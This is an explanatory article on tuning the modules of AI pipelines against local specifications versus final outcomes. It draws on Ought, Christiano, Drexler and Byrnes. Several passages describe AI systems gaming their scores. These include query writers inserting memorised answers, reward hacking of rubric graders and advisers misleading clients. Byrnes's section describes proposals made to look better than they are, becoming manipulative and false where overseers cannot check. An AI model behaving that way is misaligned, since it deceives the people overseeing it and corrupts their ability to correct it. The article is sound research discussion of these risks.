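# Tuning the modules of an AI pipeline against local specifications instead of final outcomes

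## What does it mean to tune a pipeline module on its own job?

An AI pipeline is a system of components in which one component's output becomes another's input. Each component, or module, has its own input, output and settings. A module can be a language model together with its instructions, a search engine, a classifier, a code interpreter or another tool. Many products that use large language models (LLMs, the text-trained neural networks behind chat assistants) are pipelines, partly because an LLM alone has no access to events after its training. Researchers often call these systems compound AI systems. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research laboratory.

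Builders can improve an AI pipeline in two ways. They can specify what each module should produce and tune the module until it does so, or they can score only the final result and let every module change in whatever way raises that score. Two pipelines with the same structure can end up passing quite different messages between modules, depending on which method their builders chose.

### A question-answering pipeline

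For example, a system that answers questions from a collection of documents can have three modules. A query writer, which is a language model, turns the user's question into a search query. A retriever uses the query to find passages. In the common design that Chen and colleagues describe, the retriever stores the documents as short chunks, each with a vector (a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together), and returns the *k* chunks whose vectors are nearest to the query's. Older retrievers match words instead. An answer writer, another language model, then reads the question and the passages and writes the answer.

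Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, built exactly this pipeline, with a word-matching retriever and a small model of three billion parameters in each of the two writing roles. Their questions had yes-or-no answers, for instance "Are Mount Tamalpais and Mount Diablo in the same state?" (Both are in California.)

An interface is whatever one module passes to the next. The example has two, the query and the set of passages. A local specification states what a module's output should be, given its input, in terms that someone can check without seeing the final answer. A local score measures how well the module meets its specification and depends only on the module's input and output. The outcome metric scores the finished answer, for example by comparing it with a reference answer. The local specifications for the example might be as follows.

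| Module | Input | Output | Local specification | A possible local score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query writer | The user's question | A search query | Ask for the facts that would settle the question, and add none | A reviewer's rating of the query beside the question |
| Retriever | The query | *k* passages | Return the passages most relevant to the query | The share of passages that a reviewer marks as relevant |
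| Answer writer | The question and the passages | An answer | Answer from the passages, and admit it when they do not settle the question | A reviewer's verdict on whether the passages support the answer |

### What there is to tune

Module $k$ takes an input $x_k$ and produces an output $y_k = C_k(x_k; v_k)$, where $v_k$ stands for its settings. The notation comes from *OPTIMAS* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025), a method that trains local scores to predict the final result. If the module contains a language model, its settings include the choice of model, a text prompt, usually billions of numerical weights, and a few other numbers such as the temperature, which controls how much the output varies from run to run. A retriever's settings include the number of results it returns and perhaps an embedding model. If the retriever is a commercial search engine, the builder can change almost nothing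 about it.

How a builder changes these settings depends on their type. Builders can tune prompts with prompt search, in which a program proposes several wordings, tries each on a sample of inputs and keeps the one with the best average score. In some versions, other LLMs criticise the result in words and rewrite the prompt accordingly. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 methods of this and related kinds. There are two main techniques for tuning weights. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and good outputs, and adjusts the weights until the model tends to reproduce the good outputs. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score outputs, not examples of good ones; the model samples several outputs and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For the choice of model and the few numerical settings, builders mostly try the options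 and compare.

None of these techniques determines whether a module is tuned on a local score or on the final outcome. Reinforcement learning can optimize either, and supervised fine-tuning, which looks local, can bring in the outcome through the choice of examples. In *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Ma, Gong and colleagues (2023) first trained a small query writer to imitate queries from a larger model. They kept a query only if the answer writer then got the answer right, so even clear and sensible queries could be excluded.

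### The two objectives

Let $v = (v_1, \dots, v_K)$ be all the settings of a pipeline with $K$ modules, $f(x; v)$ its final output on input $x$, and $R$ the outcome metric. End-to-end tuning looks for

$$v^{*} = \arg\max_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[R(x, f(x; v))\big],$$

the settings that give the highest outcome metric on average over the inputs. Local tuning solves a separate problem for every module $k$, with that module's own score $s_k$:

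$$v_k^{\text{local}} = \arg\max_{v_k}\; \mathbb{E}_{x_k}\big[s_k(x_k, y_k)\big], \qquad y_k = C_k(x_k; v_k).$$

In the example the final output is a nested expression, $f(x; v) = C_3\big(x,\, C_2(C_1(x; v_1); v_2);\, v_3\big)$, with the query writer $C_1$ innermost. The best value of $v_1$ under the end-to-end objective therefore depends on $v_2$ and $v_3$. If the retriever is replaced, a different style of query may become the best one. Under the local objective, the best $v_1$ depends only on the user's questions and the score $s_1$. The nesting also means that end-to-end tuning takes more computation, since a builder has to run the whole pipeline to learn whether one change to the query writer helped. Nor can the builder tell from a wrong final answer which module caused it, a difficulty known as credit assignment.

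Local tuning scores a module separately from the rest of the pipeline, but a downstream module's inputs $x_k$ still come from the modules before it. An answer writer tuned on hand-picked passages will therefore receive somewhat worse ones in use.

Whether tuning is local depends on the metric used to select changes, not on which modules change. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of systems that search and write reports, notes that most work of this type trains only the query planner and freezes everything else, yet the training signal often includes the quality of the final answer. In *ADOPT* (2025), each step of a pipeline has its own prompt optimizer, but the direction of every update comes from an estimate of how that step affects the final result. Both are end-to-end tuning in the sense used here, because the outcome metric determines which changes are kept.

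### What each objective rewards the query writer for

Suppose the query writer receives the question about the two mountains and has already learned in training that both are in California. It might write "state of Mount Tamalpais, state of Mount Diablo", or it might write "Tamalpais Diablo California California". A word-matching retriever will return passages full of the word California for the second query, and the answer writer will then probably reply yes. The second query fails the specification in the table because it adds a fact. The outcome metric scores the two queries equally whenever both lead to yes, and if the first sometimes retrieves useless passages, end-to-end tuning will favour the second, which contains the answer. When the fact added by the query writer is wrong, the retrieved passages will appear to confirm it.

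That case is invented, but real query writers tuned on outcomes have abandoned ordinary language. *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018) examined a question rewriter at Google, tuned with reinforcement learning on how accurately a fixed question-answering system answered its rewrites. For a quiz clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi, the rewriter produced "Who influenced count wrote war?" before reinforcement learning and "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?" afterwards. Nearly all the later rewrites (99.8%) began with "What is name". They were less fluent than the earlier ones, but on their own they beat the original clues by about 2% on the test set. Repeating an informative word gives it more weight in the downstream system, much as in classic search engines, and the reward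 did not favour questions a person would ask.

More recent systems use scores that fall between local and end-to-end. After the imitation stage, Ma and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning, using a reward based mostly on the accuracy of the final answer, plus a term for whether the retrieved text contained the correct answer. In *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the query writer, passage selector and answer writer all share the final answer's score, and only the query writer is penalized for splitting the question into too many parts. In *DeepRetrieval*, Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025) left the final answer out of the reward. They sent each query to a real search engine and rewarded the query writer according to how many of the known relevant documents came back. On searches of the medical literature, their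 three-billion-parameter model found 65% of the relevant publications, compared with 25% for the best earlier method.

A retrieval reward fits the formula for $s_k$ if the retriever stays fixed, because it depends only on the question and the query (with a list of relevant documents to check against), not on the final answer. But it measures the query by its effect one step downstream, so a string of odd words that suits the search engine can get the highest score. *Annotation-Free Reinforcement Learning Query Rewriting via Verifiable Search Reward* (2025) shows how closely a query writer can fit one retriever. On a collection of documents that mix text and images, the users' raw queries scored 73.8 on a standard ranking measure, and a query writer trained with that collection's retriever raised this to 82.1. Query writers trained with two other retrievers scored only about 42 and 41 there.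 Whether a score checks the module's job therefore depends on the specification. The retrieval reward is a good measure if the specification requires "a query that this retriever handles well", but not if it requires a query that a person can read as a statement of what the system is looking for.

### Ought's spectrum from process to outcome

Ought, a research organisation that worked on automating scientific literature review, draws the same contrast more generally, as a spectrum from supervising outcomes to supervising process. When people supervise outcomes, an optimizer adjusts the system's parts according to an overall signal of how well the system works. When they supervise process, they judge whether each step is the right thing to do. Ought's example of process supervision is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no earlier launches of the same telescope to go by, but expected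 it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan. Local tuning is process supervision in which each module is a step.

Ought sketches three designs for question answering. The outcome-based design trains a neural network to map questions to answers, perhaps tuning a retrieval component along with it. The process-based design trains separate networks to turn questions into search queries, search results into relevant extracts, and long answers into short ones, each from human demonstrations or human feedback on that task alone. This is local tuning of a pipeline close to the three-module example. The intermediate design keeps the separate parts but lets the query strategy develop in whatever way leads to highly rated final answers.

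Ought gives a real example for two of these sketches, and neither fits perfectly. Its example of the outcome-based design is Retro, a DeepMind language model that consults a large text database. But in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) froze Retro's retriever and trained only the parts that read what it returns. Ought's example of the intermediate design is WebGPT, OpenAI's web-browsing version of GPT-3, which it says does not imitate human queries. But in *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) did start from imitation. They recorded around 6,000 demonstrations of people using a text browser, including their commands and search queries, and trained the model to issue the same commands. They then collected about 21,500 human comparisons between finished answers and used them to build a model that predicts which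 answer people will prefer. Their best system learned its queries from imitation and used the outcome signal only to choose among complete runs. It browsed and answered 64 times and returned the answer with the highest predicted rating. Reinforcement learning against the same ratings helped less.

Where a system falls on the spectrum also depends on the scale at which one looks. Ought concedes that every neural network is outcome-based on the inside, because training adjusts each layer to make the whole network work. It places Eric Drexler's vision of AI as a collection of specialised services somewhere in the middle, since each service has a clear role but its internals are judged only by results. A locally tuned pipeline is similar, because its specifications govern what passes between modules but not what happens inside them.

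### Parts with names but no fixed meaning

The labelled boxes in a diagram may not do what their labels claim. Ought illustrates this with MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. MuZero has three networks. The representation network turns the board into an internal state, the dynamics network takes a state and a move and gives the next state, and the prediction network estimates from a state which move to play and who is winning. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) trained all three jointly, with only moves, values and rewards as targets. Although the dynamics network looks like a model of the game, they write that the internal state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". It need not correspond to any board position, and nothing in training would correct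 a mismatch. MuZero still matched its predecessor, AlphaZero, which had the rules of the games built in.

In pipeline terms, the state that MuZero's dynamics network passes to its prediction network is an interface without a specification. The state may still be readable, and MuZero shows only that high performance does not require it to be. To make the states readable, *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trained versions of MuZero with a decoder network, which turns a state back into a picture of the game, and an extra training term that keeps successive states consistent. These versions played slightly better than the plain one in two board games, and results varied from game to game on Atari. In these experiments, the additions did not obviously weaken play.

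### The last module is a special case

The answer writer, unlike the query writer, produces the pipeline's final output. If its local specification is "give the correct answer", then $s_3$ and $R$ are the same score, and with the other modules fixed, the same settings are best under both objectives. A query affects $R$ only through the passages it retrieves and the answer that follows, so local tuning and outcome tuning usually differ most for modules early in the pipeline.

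Even for the last module in the pipeline, whether the local job matches the final outcome depends on how the job is worded. In the table, the answer writer's job is to answer *from the passages*, which is narrower than answering correctly. Cao and colleagues tuned the query writer and the answer writer of their pipeline on final accuracy alone, then replaced the retrieved passage with one that implied the opposite answer, for instance by placing Mount Diablo in Nevada. Before this tuning, the answer writer followed the altered passage 86% of the time. Afterwards it did so less than 60% of the time, not far above the 51% that a model would reach if it ignored passages, although accuracy on the ordinary questions had risen. The answer writer had come to rely on its memory, which was often more reliable than an imperfect retriever. The experiment used small models and a single dataset, but the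 mechanism is clear enough, since tuning on final accuracy rewards a correct answer equally whether it comes from memory or from evidence.

Tuning modules on their own jobs seems likely to sacrifice some performance on the outcome metric, since end-to-end tuning optimizes that metric directly. In *PARM* (2026), a reward model built from the final results of two-stage pipelines beat rewards for the separate stages on all four benchmarks. Tuning can also destroy the meaning of the interfaces, so that a query is no longer a query or a cited passage is no longer the basis for the answer. Ought expects end-to-end training to do this. Whether local tuning avoids it depends on how much of the intended meaning the local score captures.

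## Why judge a module on its job instead of the final result?

Local tuning probably lowers performance somewhat, so a builder needs a reason to choose it. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) gives the fullest statement of the reasons. Ought argues that local supervision works for tasks whose outcomes arrive too late to learn from, or never arrive, and that it leaves no outcome measure for an AI system to game. Ought credits these ideas mainly to the researchers Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato.

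### Tasks whose outcomes come late or never

End-to-end tuning needs many values of the outcome metric, because the optimizer learns by comparing runs. These values are easy to get for some tasks. A program can instantly check whether a yes-or-no answer matches the reference, and a video site can soon measure whether a recommendation kept someone watching. For other tasks, Ought describes the data as somewhere between expensive and impossible to gather. Its examples include forecasting the effects of vaccines over decades, government policy, and research on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend). If AI can learn only from outcomes, it will improve fastest at tasks with quick feedback, such as persuading people in short conversations or finding new toxic molecules, and more slowly at tasks that need long-range judgement.

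Local scores avoid this delay. Ought's main example is a literature review for someone deciding whether to take iron supplements. The reviewer narrows the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each one addresses the question, studied similar people, is a randomized trial or an analysis that pools several trials, and has an acceptably low risk of bias. The reviewer then summarizes the papers that pass or, if none do, relaxes the question and searches again. Someone can check each judgement against the papers the same day, without waiting to see whether the supplements helped.

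Judging a module on its job requires a task that splits into parts people can judge separately. Ought calls this "the fundamental problem to solve" and calls the approach factored cognition. The designer can split the task, or the system can do so as it works, since splitting a task is itself something people can demonstrate and judge. Literature review suits this approach because medical researchers have learned which features of a trial make its conclusions unreliable, partly from trials that misled them. A specification such as "is it a randomized trial?" therefore applies lessons from past outcomes to a question that has no outcome yet. In a field without such lessons, a reviewer has little basis for preferring one step to another. A commenter on Ought's post similarly argued that people do not know the right process for many tasks, and that prescribing one could stop a model from finding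 a better one.

A step can also be hard to judge alone because its value depends on the rest of the project. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes (2023) imagines an AI that is designing an aeroplane and proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This may be an excellent idea or a waste of time, and an overseer who has not followed the design cannot tell which. Many other steps would look just as sensible without advancing the project, so the overseer might have to redo much of the work to pick out the useful one. The three-module pipeline is much easier to supervise because a reviewer needs only the user's question to judge a search query. However, the final result can still be poor when each module does its job well.

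### Gaming the outcome and gaming the reviewer

Ought's safety argument starts from the fact that outcome metrics are stand-ins for what people want. Nobody can write down an objective such as "cause no side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so builders use measures that do not fully separate good results from results that seem good. This matters more as optimizers get stronger. If corrupting a sensor or an institution is an easier way to raise the score than doing the work, Ought expects that a capable enough system will eventually do it. A system might avoid this if people understand every component's role and have arguments for why each will fulfil it. Ought uses the heading "safety by construction" for this idea, but claims only that such a system may avoid the failure.

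An optimizer can game a local score too. If a reviewer scores the query writer, tuning will favour whatever queries the reviewer rates highly, including ones that find nothing. Byrnes worked through this problem for a version of process supervision proposed by Holden Karnofsky, which researchers now also call MONA. In that version, an AI thinks in isolation from the internet and from people, then proposes one step. An overseer rates a sample of the proposals before anyone carries them out, and training adjusts only the thinking that led to the rated proposal. Byrnes concludes that this trains the AI to make its proposals look better than they are. He expects its explanations to become more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and false where the overseer cannot check them.

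He still accepts that the arrangement solves a narrower problem. An AI trained on outcomes may do better at its task by gaining a little money or influence that it should not have. If nobody notices, training reinforces this, and over many rounds the AI may go further. When an overseer scores a proposal before it takes effect, nothing the proposal later causes can raise the score, so the AI can exploit only the overseer's judgement. A query writer could still produce a query that earns an undeserved rating, which is a real but contained fault.

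Byrnes also doubts that "process-based" is the right name. People can read each proposal, but not the computation that produces it, so the label at first struck him as "almost a shell game". During that computation, an AI might acquire longer-term aims that local scores would not detect, because the aims do not hurt its ratings in training and affect its behaviour only in unfamiliar circumstances. Ought's version partly addresses this by seeking to limit the unreadable computation within each component and the unreadable information passed between components. Byrnes is open to the idea that a small enough component could not form a dangerous plan, but he doubts that components so small could do much useful work.

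### Approval-directed agents

Christiano's approval-directed agents are an earlier form of the same idea. He imagines an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. A goal-directed agent would choose the action that it expects to have the best consequences. Arthur instead chooses

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{the rating Hugh would give } a \text{ if he considered it at length}\big].$$

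At chess, the agent Arthur plays the moves that his overseer Hugh would think good, which are not always the best ones. This limits performance, since Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them. Christiano accepts the limit because he expects mistakes to do less harm. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may resist correction and hide the problem, whereas if Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur just behaves half-heartedly, and Hugh will probably notice. Hugh's task is also easier than defining a good future, because he only has to compare the actions available now. Christiano hopes to strengthen the agent and its overseer together, in small steps.

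Even an honest and well-informed overseer can choose a bad rating scale. Christiano supposes that Arthur sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse under him and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead accounts for how bad each mistake is, he might rate the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because it wastes only a little time. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour now has slightly more than 0.995, so Arthur takes it. The same problem can arise with any local score that marks a module's output right or wrong regardless of how bad each error would be.

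Christiano also suggests applying the rule inside the agent, so that Arthur chooses each step of his reasoning because Hugh would approve of it. An agent that maximizes only the rating of its final action may find actions that Hugh mistakenly rates highly. Hugh would not approve of a search for his mistakes, so an agent that needs his approval at every step should not do one. A pipeline with a specification for each module has much the same structure. But Hugh can misjudge the reasoning steps too, in which case the errors have only moved from the final action to the reasoning.

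### Drexler's services

Drexler's proposal resembles Ought's but relies on different safeguards. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translation, engineering design or the development of new services. Together, these services could do everything expected of a single general agent. Drexler argues that strong optimization can make such a system safer if its objective is limited in space, time and scope and penalizes both resource use and side effects, because any capability outside the task is then a waste. He compares this to vehicle design, where a race car built for speed cannot carry a load of passengers.

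Drexler's text supports Ought's remark that these services are outcome-based on the inside. He expects developers to use reinforcement learning and end-to-end training inside services, and accepts that this tends to produce black boxes. He also goes beyond the remark by describing developers who combine existing components, train the combined system on metrics for the whole task, and revise it according to the results, so that outcome tuning can cross the boundaries between components. Some components even take on roles that nobody designed. In a translation system that Drexler cites, a managing component sent sentence fragments to a few networks out of a pool of thousands, and these networks came to specialise in different aspects of language during training.

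Drexler's control therefore depends more on limiting what goes into a service than on judging how it works. Developers can restrict the information and computing power that each component receives, and, as Drexler puts it, "A component cannot transfer information that it does not have". This affects whether messages between modules keep their meaning, because a query writer that had never learned where Mount Diablo is could not put the answer into its query, however its builders tuned it. But a query writer built on a large language model already has much general knowledge, so the restriction is hard to apply in current pipelines. Drexler also warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and calls for further study of how to avoid it.

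Drexler's discussion of advice offers a way to use outcomes without rewarding manipulation. Suppose that advice $a$ brings a benefit $U$ if the client follows it and nothing otherwise. An adviser tuned on results will maximize

$$P(\text{followed} \mid a)\;\mathbb{E}[U \mid a \text{ followed}],$$

and can raise the first factor by misleading the client about costs and risks. Drexler proposes to optimize only the second factor, the expected benefit given that the client follows the advice. Persuasion then earns nothing. He adds that competition between developers may still favour advisers with appealing messages, since customers choose which adviser to use.

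### Is supervision better spent on outcomes?

A commenter on Ought's post questioned whether people should spend their limited time judging steps at all, and suggested they use it to specify the outcome better. The commenter argued that as systems grow, a modular design can become harder to understand than a learned one. They would rather predict the behaviour of a machine-learning system optimized for a known outcome in a known environment than that of an equally capable program with thousands of lines of human-written code. Both can fail on unusual inputs, but these are probably easier to generate automatically for the learned system, which makes them easier to guard against.

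The objection is strong for tasks like the question about the two mountains, where one reference answer is enough to score the whole pipeline but local tuning needs three specifications and three sets of judgements. It is weak for forecasts that span decades, because even a better-specified outcome would arrive too late to use. Local judgements also make it easier to tell which module contributed to a good or bad result. Another commenter noted that a system optimized only for an outcome on its training data may behave badly on different data, which gives the people who maintain it a practical reason to care even if they never think about catastrophic risks.

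The historical record supports training on outcomes more clearly. Ought concedes that image recognition and language processing both began with structured systems, that end-to-end learning replaced them, and that nobody knows how to make the structured ones competitive on standard benchmarks. It calls this "the bitter lesson", a phrase from the computer scientist Rich Sutton. Drexler replied that an end-to-end objective makes little sense for a system that must both converse and drive, and that competence learned in one setting often helps in another. For example, a driving system may see few children chasing balls on roads, while a model trained on playgrounds will have seen many. Large language models have since weakened his case for separate specialists, because a single general model can translate, summarise and write code. Ought's explanation was partly institutional. It wrote that DeepMind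 and OpenAI had better infrastructure for training on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and tended to prefer outcomes even where they worked worse. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* gave some evidence that they could work worse. It reported better results from scoring each step of a model's mathematical reasoning than from scoring only the final answer, although these were the steps of one model and not separate modules.

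Byrnes expects the disadvantage of judging each step to become very large as AI improves, and not only because the overseer lacks context. An AI working on laser sensors might propose buying a $225 safety standard because it is unsure of a rule, but the overseer cannot see whether it really is unsure. Training can therefore reward only the enquiries that look useful to the overseer, which may not be the ones the AI needs. He also cites move 37 in AlphaGo's match against a champion Go player. It was a strong move, but experts said their teachers would have slapped their wrists for that kind of move. An overseer who approves only moves that make sense to people would rule it out. These arguments, which apply to Karnofsky's version, are not based on measurements. Byrnes assumes that future AI will learn somewhat as a human brain does during its lifetime, and says that his conclusions may not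 carry over to large language models. He allows that for present systems there might be no disadvantage, or even an advantage. Much of the effect depends on how well an overseer, perhaps with AI assistance, can recognise good steps that they could not have thought of.

### Why outcome tuning may be hard to leave

Ought describes both approaches as attractors, meaning that once a system's design has settled into one of them, moving away is hard. The pull towards outcomes is the stronger. A builder starts with a sensible division of the task, tracks an overall metric, and then adjusts all the components together to raise it. In the notation of the two objectives,

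$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[R(x, f(x; v^{*}))\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[R(x, f(x; v^{\text{local}}))\big],$$

because the locally tuned settings are among those that end-to-end tuning can choose. A real optimizer may miss the best settings, so the inequality does not guarantee a gain in practice, but it explains why there is always a temptation to try. The adjustment, in Ought's words, "messes with the meaning of the components", and after a while nobody can interpret them separately. A local specification then no longer describes what its module does, and restoring it would probably lower the metric.

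The process attractor depends on a safeguard. Ought imagines a system in which one part proposes changes and gives reasons, and another part evaluates them. The evaluator would reject a proposal to alter weights to improve overall results if the change left a component without a clear role. Ought admits that this pull is much narrower, since it holds only within individual systems and assumes a fairly sharp line between components with clear roles and those without. A commenter doubted that the pull exists, asking why the people who maintain a system would add such a rule when they face strong pressure to optimize the final metric. The commenter suggested that the economics of reuse could favor modules instead. A robot arm could run on one network trained end-to-end, or on a general vision network and a general action network that exchange a shared description of objects. The general networks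 are likely to be much cheaper, because many applications share the cost of training them. Reuse would also protect the shared description, since tuning it for one robot could break it for the others.

In 2022 Ought judged that process-based systems were ahead, because most systems used little machine learning and the rest mostly used it for small, understandable steps such as search and ranking. That may still be true of software in general, but it is not how developers train the leading reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. Developers have also moved toward training web-search agents on final results, including many of the query planners in *Deep Research* and the pipeline of Cao and colleagues.

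Reuse has also spread, since many pipelines start from a general language model that someone else trained. The commenter who raised the economics of reuse was unsure whether a fine-tuned copy of such a model has the safety properties of a process-based system or an outcome-based one. Google's question rewriter drifted away from ordinary language, which suggests that the answer depends largely on the score used in fine-tuning.

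## How is a module's local specification written and scored?

Scoring a module locally requires a description of what it should do and a way to check whether an output does it. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) call these the statement specification and the solution specification. For some tasks, one specification serves as both. The equation $x^3 - x = 0$ gives the problem, and anyone can check a solution by substituting it into the equation. The question "What is the longest river in the world?" is equally clear, but a reader who does not know the answer cannot tell that "the Mississippi" is wrong. A query writer's statement specification is to ask for the facts that would settle the question and add none. A reviewer's rating becomes a usable solution specification only when someone says what the reviewer should look for.

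Stoica and colleagues argue that LLM engineering lacks clear specifications. Early car makers fitted parts by hand, and a door from one Ford Model K would not fit another without adjustment. Interchangeable parts made cars cheaper to build and repair. Similarly, a database's optimizer may change how fast a query runs but never its result, so engineers can replace it without changing the rest of the database. They think few people have combined LLM services into larger systems because the services lack such specifications. They argue by analogy and do not test the claim. The argument applies better to systems that people need to repair than to systems that only need to perform well.

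### Scores from labelled outputs

The most direct local score compares a module's output with a label prepared in advance. For the retriever, the label is a list of passages that answer the question, and the score is the share of those passages it returns. Labelling is expensive because people have to read the passages, but each later comparison takes very little compute. The score is unreliable when the labels are incomplete, because the retriever gets no credit for returning a useful passage that nobody marked.

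A query has no single correct label because many different queries can be good. *QueStER* (2025), which trains a model to write keyword queries, therefore uses a retrieval reward, as DeepRetrieval does. For question answering, Jiang and colleagues used the answer as the label and based the reward on how high a passage containing it ranked.

This reward encouraged the query writer to do what the specification forbids. Jiang and colleagues used a second language model to find and remove answers that the query writer had added from memory. The rate of such additions was 41.5% on TriviaQA (trivia questions), 22.1% on Natural Questions (questions from Google searches), and 4.6% on SQuAD (questions people wrote about given passages). Removing the answers eliminated most of the improvement in retrieval on TriviaQA. Jiang and colleagues present the query writer's behavior as a sensible adaptation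 to each dataset, which it is if retrieval is the only aim.

*QREF* (2026) describes a narrower label for systems that search several times. For each search, the label lists the entities that the results should mention. The trainer runs both the original and the refined queries, and sorts each entity by whether both sets of queries, only one or neither found it. The reward is a weighted average over the entities. Comparing the two sets can separate what the refinement added from what the search would have found anyway, but the trainer has to search twice.

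A poorly chosen formula can spoil the score even when the label is good. *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) tuned a three-billion-parameter model to rewrite captions so that a fixed image search would find the right photograph. The search used CLIP, which turns texts and images into comparable vectors. At first, the model was rewarded for similarity between the rewritten caption and the target photograph. On a set of Chinese captions, similarity rose throughout training, but the share of captions that put the right photograph at the top of the results fell sharply. The model had learned to add phrases such as "real-world environment" and "atmosphere and mood".

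Zhang and colleagues explain this by splitting each image vector $z$ into the average over the collection, $\mu$, and a remainder $\tilde z$ specific to that image. For a query vector $q$,

$$q^\top z = q^\top \mu + q^\top \tilde z.$$

Generic words raise $q^\top\mu$, which is the same for every image, so every similarity goes up and the order need not improve. The target $z^+$ outranks another image $z^-$ only if $q^\top(\tilde z^+ - \tilde z^-) > 0$, where $\mu$ has cancelled. They therefore rewarded the target's rank $r$ among $N$ images instead,

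$$R = 1 - \frac{2(r-1)}{N-1},$$

which runs from 1 for first place to −1 for last. With this reward, the target appeared in the first ten results 4.9 to 6.6 percentage points more often than with an untuned rewriter, averaged over five benchmarks and depending on the version of CLIP.

### Checks that a program can run

Programmers often give software a contract, with a precondition that its input must satisfy and a postcondition that its output must satisfy. A postcondition can be partial, covering only some of what makes an output correct. Stoica and colleagues suggest that a language model could derive one from a request. For example, a question about the tallest building west of the Mississippi would lead to a check on the building's coordinates. This check takes very little computation and rejects some wrong answers, but it cannot confirm that the building is the tallest. Many LLM providers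 offer checks that an output follows a fixed format, but these mostly test syntax rather than meaning.

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) added checks on module outputs to DSPy, a framework in which builders declare modules and an optimizer works out the prompts. When an output fails a check, the pipeline reruns the module that produced it, with the failed output and an error message in the prompt. If the output still fails after the maximum number of retries set by the builder, a hard check (Assert) stops the pipeline, while a soft check (Suggest) logs a warning and lets it continue.

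The query writer had two soft checks, which required each query to be shorter than 100 characters and different from earlier queries for the same question. On 500 hard test questions that needed several searches, retries raised the rate at which GPT-3.5's queries passed the checks from 66.2% to 88.0%. The share of relevant passages retrieved rose from 36.6% to 39.0%, and correct answers rose from 41.6% to 43.0%. The gain in correct answers could be due to chance.

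The checks helped more when used to choose examples for the prompts. DSPy's optimizer collects runs with a correct final answer and shows them to the modules as demonstrations. Singhvi and colleagues noticed that some of these runs had wrong intermediate outputs. When the runs also had to go through the checks, correct answers rose from 40.4% to 46.2%, even though no checks ran during the test.

Checks on the same module can conflict. In a task that turned answers into tweets, retries raised the share of tweets without hashtags from 19.8% to 67.6%. The share containing the correct answer fell from 46.0% to 41.0%, the share faithful to the sources fell from 79.0% to 70.4%, and overall quality did not change. Singhvi and colleagues suspect that repairing one fault reintroduced another.

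The two checks on queries don't test meaning, so "Tamalpais Diablo California California", which has 38 characters, passes both. A program could reject any place name that isn't in the question, which would catch "California" but not "the Golden State".

### Graders with a rubric

Judging meaning usually takes a person or a language model. A rubric guides the judgement with a list of criteria, each with a weight, that the grader marks as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use the following score. If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$, negative for something undesirable, and the grader's mark $g_k$ is 1 when the criterion holds and 0 otherwise, then

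$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}.$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an exact check against a known answer is formally a rubric with a single criterion. Builders can also combine exact checks with rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, covers work in which using exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones did better than using either alone, and work that penalized bad reasoning behind correct answers. For the answer writer, a builder might check the yes or no exactly and add a criterion that the passages support it. That criterion would count against an answer writer that ignores its passages, as the one in Cao and colleagues' pipeline often did.

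Human graders are slow and expensive, so training usually relies on a model to grade, and cheap models make many mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the majority vote of three frontier models on answers to medical and scientific questions. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority on 92% of criteria in both fields. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and its errors were mostly lenient. In science it wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. Leniency is the more serious fault in a grader used for tuning, because tuning reinforces whatever earns undeserved credit. The three frontier models agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another, though they can also be wrong.

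### A worked specification for the query writer

In the specification below, a program checks the format and a grader checks the meaning. The weights are a matter of judgement. Here, an added fact lowers the score more than a missing element does.

| Part | Requirement | Weight | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | One question in ordinary language | None | Program |
| Required content | Names everything the question is about | +3 | Grader |
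| Required content | Asks for the property on which the answer turns | +3 | Grader |
| Forbidden content | States or hints at a fact that is not in the question, including a possible answer | −4 | Grader |
| Forbidden content | Contains filler, or the same word twice in a row | −2 | Grader |
| Format | One line of ordinary words, under 100 characters, without search operators | Total score is 0 if broken | Program |
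| Grader may see | The question, the query and the criteria | None | Builder |
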